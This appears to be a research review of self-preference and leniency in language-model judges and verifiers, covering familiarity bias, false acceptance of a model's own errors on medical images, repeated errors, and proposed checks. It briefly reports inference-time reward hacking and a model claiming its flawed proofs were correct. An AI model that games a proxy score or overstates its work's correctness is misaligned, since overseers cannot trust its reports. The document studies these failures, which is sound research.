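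Noise in the scores makes the outcome less certain, but b still cancels. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, A beats B in 36% of direct comparisons when w is 0.5 and 92% when w is 0. Averaging several scores for each answer would help the selector when w is 0 but hurt it when w is 0.5, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. With 16 scores per answer and a w of 0.5, A's chance of beating B falls from 36% to 8%.

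An observer who sees only the selector's choices can't tell why B won. A selector with no preference for familiar text would make the same choices if it misjudged the answers' quality as 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference about its presentation. Any correction requires an extra assumption, which researchers have to state and test. An answer key would reveal that B is wrong, but this single pool still wouldn't show whether the selector favored familiar text or made a mistake in checking the answer.

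The same paper tested fifteen judges for a preference for long answers and found a strong one in cheap judges and none in frontier judges. If the preference for familiar text varies as much, an estimate of w for one selector will be of little use in predicting w for another.

### Where the bonus matters again

Self-preference bias cancels only when every candidate gets the same bonus and the scores are used only to rank the candidates. Several common setups break one of these conditions.

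The bonus does not cancel when scores are compared with a fixed acceptance threshold. Suppose the developer sets the system to return an answer only if it scores at least 0.45, and otherwise to send the question to a larger model. A, B and C all pass with the bonus, but none would pass without it. The bonus therefore determines whether the system uses the larger model, even though it leaves the order unchanged. It can also change which answer the user receives if the model samples one answer at a time and stops at the first that passes. If C comes first, the bonus makes it pass, so the model stops there and never generates A. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would correct for the bonus, but the developer would need to know that b was 0.3.

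A yes/no question about quality also has a threshold, though it is unstated. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) asked models whether single answers met their "standards of quality". To separate self-preference from leniency, it gave equal weight to accepting the model's own answers and rejecting those of other models. A model that accepts everything then scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses. A model that accepts 90% of its own answers and 80% of the others scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. Without the other models' answers, we could not tell that most of the 90% was general leniency.

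The bonus also affects the ranking when one candidate comes from another model. Suppose the developer adds such an answer, E, with a quality of 0.95 and a familiarity of −1.2, for a score of 0.35. E would win without the bonus, since B scores 0.30, but the bonus raises B to 0.60, so B wins and E ties with D for last place. Any bonus above 0.05 puts B ahead. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting a judge's estimated self-preference from its scores. This could correct the comparison with E, but it would not help the selector choose among A, B, C and D, because it lowers all four scores by the same amount.

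A cap on the rating scale can let the bonus change the selector's choice even when the selector wrote every answer. If no score can exceed 0.50, the bonus raises A, B and C to that limit, and the selector has to choose among them at random. Landesberg's proof doesn't cover this case, because the cap makes different scores equal. The cap happens to help in this pool, since the selector now picks A a third of the time, whereas without the bonus it would always have picked B. But if A had been the clear favourite before the bonus, the cap would have erased its lead.

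Ties are common. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, mainly because it used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. These ties aren't evidence of a bonus, but when scores are this coarse, even a small bonus could make more answers indistinguishable.

A label can also give the bonus to only one of the model's own answers, as when the prompt labels a draft but not its revision. Suppose the label adds 0.3 to the score of draft D. Then D scores 0.35 and revision A scores 0.25, so the model keeps its wrong draft. Without the label, A would win by 0.25 to 0.05, so the error comes from the label rather than from familiarity.

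Leaving the revision unlabelled may not be neutral either. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked labels in the order expert, human, language model and unknown. A label that names the model could instead lower the text's score, as it did for Gemini in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025). Gemini's b in the equation was negative for labelled text, so it would have been too ready to replace a draft under its own name.

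A draft's position in the conversation may matter more than a label saying who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output in the current conversation than when a user's message presented the same action in a new one. When the action stayed in the user's message and only the label changed, average ratings of insecure patches typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale.

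The effects of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues and Chae and colleagues measured are closer in size than their conclusions suggest. Khullar and colleagues conclude that stated authorship has little effect, but their 0.5 points is 5% of the range on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues measured between "self" and "other" labels is about 7% of the range on a scale from 1 to 7. Even an effect of 5% can decide between two good candidates.

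If a system leaves the draft in the model's earlier turn and puts the revision in the user's message, the model could therefore favour the draft even when neither is labelled. Khullar and colleagues had models rate one action at a time, so they did not directly test a choice between a draft and its revision. Putting both versions in a new conversation would remove the difference in where they appear.

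### When familiarity improves the choice

In the pool of four, familiarity favoured a wrong answer, but it can also favour a right one, depending on how familiarity and quality vary together in the pool.

The calculation is easiest for a selector that picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp(score), instead of always picking the highest. This is how a model samples tokens at a temperature of 1, with scores in place of logits. The factor exp(b) multiplies exp(score) for every answer and cancels. Let p_i be the probability of answer i. If w rises slightly, p_i changes at the rate p_i × (f_i − f̄), where f_i is the familiarity of answer i and f̄ is the average familiarity under the current probabilities. Answers that are more familiar than average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each change by the quality q_i and adding them up gives

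rate of change of expected quality with w = Σ_i p_i × q_i × (f_i − f̄) = covariance of quality and familiarity.

If the better answers tend to be more familiar, the covariance is positive and a little more weight on familiarity helps, whereas more weight hurts if the covariance is negative.

Familiarity can help the selector when the usual answer is right. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon", as replies to a question about France, have familiarities of −0.22 and −1.94 under the invented probabilities used earlier. Suppose their qualities are 1 and 0. When w is 0, the covariance is 0.34 and the selector picks Paris 73% of the time. When w is 0.5, it picks Paris 86% of the time.

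In the pool of four, the usual answer is wrong, and the covariance at w = 0 is −0.016. Raising w to 0.5 lowers A's chance of being selected from 30% to 26%. The change is small because the scores are close, so exp(score) gives the four answers nearly even odds. If the selector instead uses exp(10 × score), which favors higher scores more strongly, the same increase in w lowers A's chance from 79% to 29%.

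The competition problem from the opening example, where wrong answers outnumbered right ones, has the same structure if the wrong solutions were the familiar ones. But solutions that reach a common answer may not have familiar wording, because many differently worded solutions can end in the same number.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive a closely related condition for systems that sample several answers and choose among them using a proxy, an imperfect score that stands in for true quality. They convert the proxy scores to percentiles and vary how strongly the selection follows them. Expected quality then changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true quality and the proxy percentile. Their condition covers the whole score, whereas the one above isolates the part due to familiarity.

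The covariance depends on the current probabilities, so its sign can change as w rises. Suppose the candidates are a garbled answer, a good one and a slick but mistaken one, with qualities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and familiarities of −3.0, −1.0 and −0.6. The expected quality is 0.56 when w is 0 and rises to 0.63 when w is 1, because the selector now almost never picks the garbled answer. It then falls to 0.59 when w is 3 and 0.51 when w is 10, because the selector increasingly picks the mistaken answer over the good one. A weak preference for familiar text can therefore improve a selector's choices even when a strong one would make them worse.

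Khalaf and colleagues showed a similar reversal with 60,000 answers by a small model, Pythia-1.4B, to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true score except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. As the number of samples grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. A larger pool was more likely to contain an answer that the proxy overrated.

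They also state a theorem that expected quality has at most one such turning point for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer at percentile u of the proxy, on a scale from 0 to 1, has quality u − u^10 + u^100. The expected quality of the top-scoring answer among n samples is then n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100). This rises to 0.55 for 4 samples, falls to 0.45 for 25 and rises to 0.92 for 1,000, so it has two turning points. It is reasonable to expect a single turning point when quality rises and then falls as the proxy increases, but a developer who sees quality drop at one pool size can't assume that it will keep dropping as the pool grows.

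### Where the assumptions may fail

The bonus cancels only if it is the same for every answer, but a model may be more confident that it wrote some of its samples than others. If the bonus is b times that confidence, only the average confidence cancels. In the pool of four, A trails B by 0.05. With a b of 0.3, A would overtake B if the selector were more than 17 percentage points more confident that it wrote A than that it wrote B.

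The opposite is more likely if models more readily identify text as their own when it is familiar to them. If confidence rises by 0.2 for each unit of familiarity, the bonus adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the effective weight on familiarity. A selector with a w of 0.35 would pick A under a fixed bonus, but the graded bonus raises its effective weight to 0.41, above the limit of 0.4, so it picks B. Its choices would look the same as those of a selector with a stronger preference for familiar text.

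The bonus may also depend on quality. Khullar and colleagues had a model rate its own patches for software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, which uses tests to check whether a patch works. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failed ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it had produced the patch in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The ratings of failed patches rose more than those of working ones.

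A bonus of this kind doesn't cancel, because worse answers receive a larger one. Suppose the bonus equals b − c × quality, where c is the rate at which it shrinks as quality rises. The score then contains (1 − c) × quality, so quality counts for less while familiarity counts for as much as before. In the pool of four, the limit on w falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 − c). If c is 0.5, A wins only if w is below 0.2.

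The SWE-bench test is limited as evidence about selectors in two ways. The patches addressed different problems, so the model didn't have to compare several answers to the same problem. And the failed patches' ratings rose most when the model rated them in the conversation that had produced them. A selector that receives all the candidates in a new prompt is closer to the condition with an AUROC of 0.99, even though it wrote them all.

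The equation also gives each answer a score that doesn't depend on the other candidates, which is doubtful when the selector sees several at once. With fixed scores, a selector that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that language model judges break this rule. An occasional violation could come from noise, but one that persists over many repetitions would show that no single set of scores can explain the choices.

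The weight on familiarity may depend on the format. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites findings that judges give more weight to superficial traits such as length and tone when they compare two answers than when they score each separately. If the selector had a w of 0.3 when scoring answers separately and 0.5 when comparing them, it would choose A with separate scores and B with direct comparison. Direct comparison could still be better overall because it reduces ties. In Landesberg's tests of GPT-5 on matched pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and GPT-5 chose the better answer more often.

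Seeing the answers together can also reintroduce a bonus for some of them. If three are written alike and the fourth is not, the selector might take the fourth for someone else's work, although no experiment described here has tested this. The content of the other answers may also influence the selector. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes earlier work in which persuasive cues, including majority opinions, raised judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions. When three of four answers agree, the list contains such a cue even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT-OSS-20B rejected three matching wrong answers in the opening example. But where it occurs, an answer's score depends on how many of the other samples repeat its result, which the equation doesn't include.

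## Why models accept their own wrong answers

A model can judge its answers one at a time as right or wrong instead of ranking them. The model that writes an answer is called the solver and the model that checks it is called the verifier, and one model can be both. A developer can use the verdicts for rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. If a model adds a fixed bonus to the score of any text it wrote, the bonus can change these verdicts, even though it would not change a ranking of the model's own answers.

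The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier calls correct. If the solver gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the verifier accepts 28 of those 40 answers, the rate is 70%. The verifier's overall accuracy can hide a high false acceptance rate. If the solver is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it catches none of the wrong answers.

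Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced a measure of how much a verifier helps:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the false acceptance rate, then

precision = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

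Suppose the solver's accuracy is 0.60 and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If it also accepts 70% of wrong answers, then out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 28 wrong ones. Its precision is 0.659, a gain of 5.9 percentage points over the solver's accuracy. If it accepts only 30% of wrong answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.818 and the gain is 21.8 points. A verifier that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones has a gain of zero, however strict it is.

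An earlier measure, the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024), also measures how much a verifier improves a solver's performance. Lu and colleagues compared the gains predicted by their version with the actual gains from rejection sampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs. The two were correlated, more strongly when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

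Lu and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine datasets, which included Sudoku and other logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, and factual questions. A model acting as verifier reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Its prompt described every solution as a "student's answer", so no label identified the verifier's own answers.

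Each of the 21 post-trained models checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Gains were smallest for self-checking, slightly larger within a family, and largest across families. Models that solved the problems better did not gain more from checking themselves. They had higher false acceptance rates for their own and their family's answers, but slightly lower rates for answers from other families.

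Part of the difference in gain may come from the solver's accuracy rather than the verifier's leniency. When a strong model checks its own answers, more of them are already right, which leaves less to improve. In the example above, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones adds 21.8 points to a solver with an accuracy of 0.60, but would add only 6.4 points to one with an accuracy of 0.90. Averages for a strong model checking other model families include many weaker solvers, which have more room for gains.

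This arithmetic doesn't explain the higher false acceptance rates, but the difficulty of the mistakes might. A strong solver makes few mistakes, and they are probably harder to spot than a weak solver's. The other models in its family tend to be strong too, so the three averages don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the verifier's relationship to the solver.

To study that relationship more directly, Lu and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems from 12 of the post-trained models. They converted the solutions into numerical representations of meaning and calculated the average similarity for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. This held both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

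This analysis excludes self-checking because it gives only one data point per model. The correlation therefore covers 24 solver-verifier pairs from the same family and 108 from different families. It's reasonable to expect the trend to continue when a model checks its own answers, but that is an extrapolation.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis using how familiar a solver's text was to the verifier instead of similarity in meaning. Because some solvers write text that is predictable to every model, the researchers subtracted each solver's average familiarity across verifiers. Verifiers again accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text was more familiar to them. Greater familiarity was associated with lower gains across model families but slightly higher gains within them.

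These results are equally consistent with a preference for familiar text and with shared mistakes. Two models that make the same wrong assumption will often write similar solutions, and a verifier that shares the assumption could accept such a solution for its reasoning rather than its familiar wording.

### Models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models may gain little from self-checking for another reason, because they already check their work while solving problems. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "reconsider", and found at least one in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained the least from a separate check of their own answers.

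When a model checks its work while solving, its false acceptance rate can rise even if its ability to find errors stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its separate check accepts every right answer and catches 24 of the 40 wrong ones. It accepts 60 right and 16 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is 40% and its gain is 18.9 points. Now suppose it catches and corrects the same 24 errors while solving. It then gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and the separate check accepts all of them. Its false acceptance rate is now 100% and its gain is zero, although it is much better at solving the questions and no more biased.

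The keyword count is a rough measure of self-checking. A model can write "wait" without finding an error, or substitute its answer back into an equation without using any of the counted keywords. Four families are also too few to separate self-checking from other differences in training. But the explanation is plausible, so a small gain is not in itself evidence of self-preference.

### Own errors in medical images

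Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, examined wrong answers specifically. They used their auditing framework, VeriMap, to test six small open-weight vision-language models on five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model first answered a question, such as which organ or abnormality an image shows. In a new conversation, the same model was given the image, the question and its earlier answer, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The prompt did not identify who had written the answer.

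On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so their verdicts carried little information. In a later experiment with the same models, the average accuracy of the answers started at 41.2%. At that accuracy, these acceptance rates give a verifier gain of only about 3 points.

Much of this leniency applies to any proposed answer. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer and asked it to judge a different answer to the same question. It accepted the second answer too in 73.3% of cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68.

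To find out whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors, the researchers had all six models judge the wrong answers that each of them had given. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers, all without author labels. They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = verifier + solver + dataset + own-error effect + question and answer effects.

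Here p is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The verifier term accounts for models that accept almost anything, and the solver term accounts for models whose errors are unusually convincing. The own-error effect is the remaining difference in acceptance when the solver and verifier are the same model. The researchers report it as an odds ratio, where the odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection.

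The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts another model's wrong answer half the time would accept its own wrong answer 70% to 90% of the time. The table shows this conversion for each model. Its last two columns come from a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and show how many percentage points more often a model accepted its own answers than other models'.

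| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Acceptance of own errors if others' are at 50% | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
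| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |

The effect looks larger in odds ratios than in percentage points, where the difference averages 17.6 for wrong answers. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio but a difference of only 13.0 points. One reason is that the regression controls for differences between individual questions and answers. On many questions a verifier would accept or reject almost any answer, so even a large odds ratio changes few verdicts. If a verifier accepts 90% of other models' errors, for example, an odds ratio of 8.53 raises its acceptance of its own errors only to 99%.

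The effect is also larger than the average surplus of 4.8 percentage points that Roytburg and colleagues found in text. Their judges saw the losing answer beside a better one. A verifier that sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, so its own mistake may influence the verdict more.

### Favouritism or a repeated error

Models also accepted their own right answers more readily, by 10.5 percentage points on average. The increase was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that general self-preference can't fully explain why models accept their own errors. This evidence is fairly weak because verifiers accept most right answers anyway, which leaves less room for an increase. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points, the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers for any of the six models after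 correction for multiple tests.

Accepting more of its own right answers doesn't prove that a model favours them either. Suppose a verifier solves each question again and accepts any answer that matches its result. If it answered a question correctly the first time, it will probably do so again and accept its earlier answer. But it may be unable to solve a question that another model answered correctly, and so may reject that answer. It would therefore accept more of its own answers, right and wrong, without preferring its own text.

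Jin and colleagues tested how often models repeat their errors by having them answer questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate count of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, while 8.3% of the new answers were correct and 16.0% contained a different or unresolved error. Hiding the first answer therefore did little to help, so most of these errors can't be caused by the model seeing its first answer.

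However, a model at a temperature of 0 will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, even if two answers were almost equally likely, so a repeated answer doesn't always reflect a deep misconception. Jin and colleagues used this setting when they tested re-solving as a way to filter answers. If they also used it in the experiment that produced the 79.0%, that figure partly reflects the lack of random variation.

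In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models answer each trivia or science question once at temperature 0 and 15 times at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

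Models were also worse at detecting their self-consistent errors than their other errors. Tan and colleagues asked four models whether their answers were true and used the probability of "True" as a score. Across the two datasets, the average AUROC was 0.66 for self-consistent errors and 0.79 for other errors, where guessing would give 0.5. Checking whether the samples agreed worked even less well for self-consistent errors, with an AUROC often below 0.5, because the samples agreed perfectly and so made the wrong answers look reliable.

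The answer's place in the conversation can also affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own turn, and let the model continue. He defined

blind spot = 1 − share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's message.

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when errors appear in its own turn instead of the user's message. The average was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models without training for long reasoning. A model with that blind spot that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message would correct only 28.4% in its own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The errors were inserted and not written by the models, so the effect comes from where the error appears in the conversation,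 not from who wrote it.

Tsui got a very different result with errors that models had made themselves. When he moved these errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The inserted errors included mistakes in sums that almost any model can do, whereas the natural errors were ones the models had just made. Where an error appears in the conversation may therefore matter a lot if the model can recognise it, and much less if it is an error the model tends to make. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that models accepted their answers at similar rates whether they judged them immediately after writing them or as an outside judge who could see the same reasoning.

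VeriMap used a new conversation for every check, so it avoided the effect that Tsui measured. The high odds ratios could still come from repeated errors, familiar wording or other features of a model's answers. Jin and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism. Their prompt asked for concise answers, which leaves little room for style, so repeated errors are the more plausible explanation. The researchers could test this by comparing a verifier's verdicts on the same wrong answer from itself and from another model.

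### How a repeated error affects selection

A model that chooses among its own samples can pick a wrong answer because it makes the same error again when it checks them, even if it has no preference for its own text. Suppose that, for one question, a model reaches the same wrong result in 75% of attempts, the right result in 8% and various other results in 17%. A pool of eight samples then has a 49% chance of containing at least one right answer. If the model solves the question again and picks a sample that matches its new result, that result will be the common wrong answer 75% of the time and the right one only 8% of the time. Solving the question several more times and following the majority would make the wrong choice even more likely.

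This process does not depend on who wrote the samples. The model would make the same choice if another model had written them all in unfamiliar wording. A preference for familiar text, by contrast, could make the model favor one of two samples with the same result.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which the judge first answers the question itself and then explicitly uses that answer as a reference when it assesses another model's answer. This helped judges identify wrong answers when their own answer was right. But when their own answer was wrong, they judged less accurately than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, since a wrong reference can lead a judge to reject a right answer.

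Repeated errors also make verifier gain overestimate the improvement from rejection sampling. Suppose a solver takes a two-question test and always gets the first question right but always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Its accuracy is 50%. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its precision is 75%, so verifier gain is 25 points. But accuracy stays at 50% under rejection sampling, because the solver resamples each question until the verifier accepts an answer, and every answer it gives to the second question is wrong.

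Lu and colleagues rule out this extreme case by assuming that the solver has some chance of answering each question correctly. But a small chance makes little difference. If the solver were right on 1% of its attempts at the second question, even unlimited resampling would raise accuracy only to 51.5%. Their measure pools the answers to all questions, whereas rejection sampling returns one answer to each. The correlation they found in practice shows that the measure ranks solver-verifier pairs fairly well, but not that it predicts the size of the improvement.

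A different verifier may help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to detect self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. On science questions, a classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825. Using Llama-3.1-70B's activity on the same answers raised it to 0.874, and using that of Qwen2.5-72B, which is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, raised it to 0.869. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier's size.

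Other studies disagree about how much switching to a different model family helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when judges compared pairs of answers, their errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. This may be because most developers train similar tastes into their models, and those tastes affect choices between answers, while a wrong fact may be peculiar to one model. The 9.6% figure also counts only errors that the second model repeated in every sample.

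### A check based on one visible difference

Jin and colleagues argue that a check should do more than solve the same problem again. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers that the model has already accepted. It has three stages:

- **Contrast:** The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. It then compares the two answers, this time without the image, and writes a neutral question about a visible difference between them.
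- **Measure:** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what the image shows.
- **Bind:** The model receives this record and both answers in random order, without knowing which is the original, and picks the one that the record supports. If it doesn't pick the original answer, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

Suppose the accepted answer says an abnormality is in the left lung and the second answer says it is in the right. The neutral question could ask which side of the image the abnormality is on. The second answer determines what to look for, but it isn't treated as evidence against the first.

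The strongest competing method that Jin and colleagues tested has the model describe relevant findings before it sees the proposed answer. They report that MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by "14.6 percentage" relative to this method, meaning percentage points. Averaged over the six models, false acceptance was 59.4% with the competing method and 44.8% with MirageCheck, a relative reduction of about 25%. Averaged over the five datasets, however, the rates were 58.9% and 39.5%, a difference of 19.4 points. Both sets of averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so they should match. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

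According to the averages by model, MirageCheck reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 71.0% with the simple check to 44.8%, but it also reduces acceptance of right answers from about 81% to 64%. At a solver accuracy of 41.2%, these changes would raise the verifier gain from about 3 points to 9.

Stricter standards alone can't explain the improvement. On the PMC-VQA dataset, randomly withdrawing as many acceptances as MirageCheck did lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Withdrawing an acceptance whenever a second answer disagreed with the first raised it to 58.2%, and MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. On a subset of the PathVQA dataset, removing any of MirageCheck's three stages made the results worse.

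It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from the extra computation. MirageCheck uses an average of 9.17 model calls per answer. A majority vote over nine simple checks had a higher false acceptance rate, but the researchers ran those checks at a temperature of 0, where nine verdicts on the same prompt should be nearly identical. Nine varied checks would have been a fairer comparison.

MirageCheck was better at preventing losses in accuracy than at improving answers. In one experiment, the solver received the verifier's verdict and explanation and revised its answer, for up to five rounds. Average accuracy started at 41.2% and fell to 38.6% with the simple check, but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck. The share of initially wrong answers that led to at least one false acceptance was 87.7% with the simple check and 42.7% with MirageCheck, although it was higher with MirageCheck for MedGemma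 on three of the five datasets. Jin and colleagues did not test whether MirageCheck helps a model choose from a list of its own answers.

### Beyond medical images

The false acceptance rate is probably lower than 71.0% for other kinds of questions. Jin and colleagues compared samples of medical and ordinary images and found that the rates for five models were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. They treat this as a reason to study medical images, not as proof that the medical subject matter causes the difference.

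Checking an answer about an image often requires the model to find the same detail it missed the first time. Some other tasks are easier to check than to solve. A completed Sudoku grid, for instance, is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit once and the original clues are unchanged. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. Even so, self-checking brought little gain on any of their nine datasets.

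There is some evidence that models have the same weakness when checking mathematical proofs. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems that at first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The paper reports that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, but doesn't compare this with how it judged other models' proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that, when it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, tended to claim the proof was correct even if a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. The developers then rewarded the model in training for admitting its errors.

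Not all verifiers lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. It also cites a specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In that test, the researchers created the wrong solutions by corrupting existing solutions, which may have made them easier to spot.

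Models can also err toward rejecting correct answers when they write programs to do the checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. A program applies the rules that the model wrote down, so it can be too strict in a way that a model giving its own verdict is not.

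## Whether models choose well among their own samples

A verifier that accepts most of its own wrong answers could still choose well from a pool of candidates, because choosing only requires ranking the right answers above the wrong ones. The test is whether the model's choices are correct more often than random draws from the same pool.

### An early test that found little skill

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* with 14 models, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo. Each model had to return the number of the best answer in its pool. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench).

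Jiang and colleagues report that when models chose among their own answers, the gain over drawing one at random was not statistically significant in 54 of 56 tests. The 56 include one combination they did not run, GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, because GPT-4 graded that benchmark. On GSM8K, 77.7% of LLaMA-3 70B's randomly drawn answers were right, compared with 78.8% of those it chose. On TriviaQA, choosing lowered LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 37.1% to 20.2%.

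Part of LLaMA-2 7B's loss may come from the scoring. When a model returned no valid number, the researchers gave it the score of the worst answer in the pool. They considered this lenient, since an invalid answer to the original question would have scored zero, but it is harsh compared with a random draw, which always picks an answer. LLaMA-2 7B returned no valid number on 25.8% of the trivia questions. If those questions were as easy as the rest, drawing at random whenever the choice was invalid would recover at most 0.258 × 37.1 = 9.6 of the 16.9 points lost. Accuracy also depended on the form of the request. It was 29.3% when the model had to copy out the best answer instead of giving its number, although 28.0% of its responses were still invalid.

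The same rule may also have understated a gain on GSM8K, where LLaMA-2 70B improved from 44.0% to 46.2% even though 13.3% of its choices were invalid. By the same calculation, replacing the invalid choices with random draws could have added as much as 5.9 points.

A gain that isn't significant may still be real. For the mathematics and question-answering tasks, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which one of the two answers was right and the other wrong:

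z = (only the chosen answer right − only the random answer right) / √(sum of the two).

LLaMA-3 70B's gain of 1.1 points on GSM8K is about 15 of 1,319 questions. The p-value of 0.25 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +4 points, so the result is compatible with both no skill and a useful improvement.

Some of the published p-values also look too high. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-3 70B's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.3%, a net gain of about 197 of the 17,944 questions listed in the paper. At those accuracies, the two answers could have differed in correctness on at most 12,650 questions, so z would be at least 1.75 and p at most 0.04, but the published value is 0.09. By the same calculation, the TriviaQA gains of LLaMA-2 13B and LLaMA-3 70B Instruct would also be significant. The researchers may have run the test on a subset of the questions.

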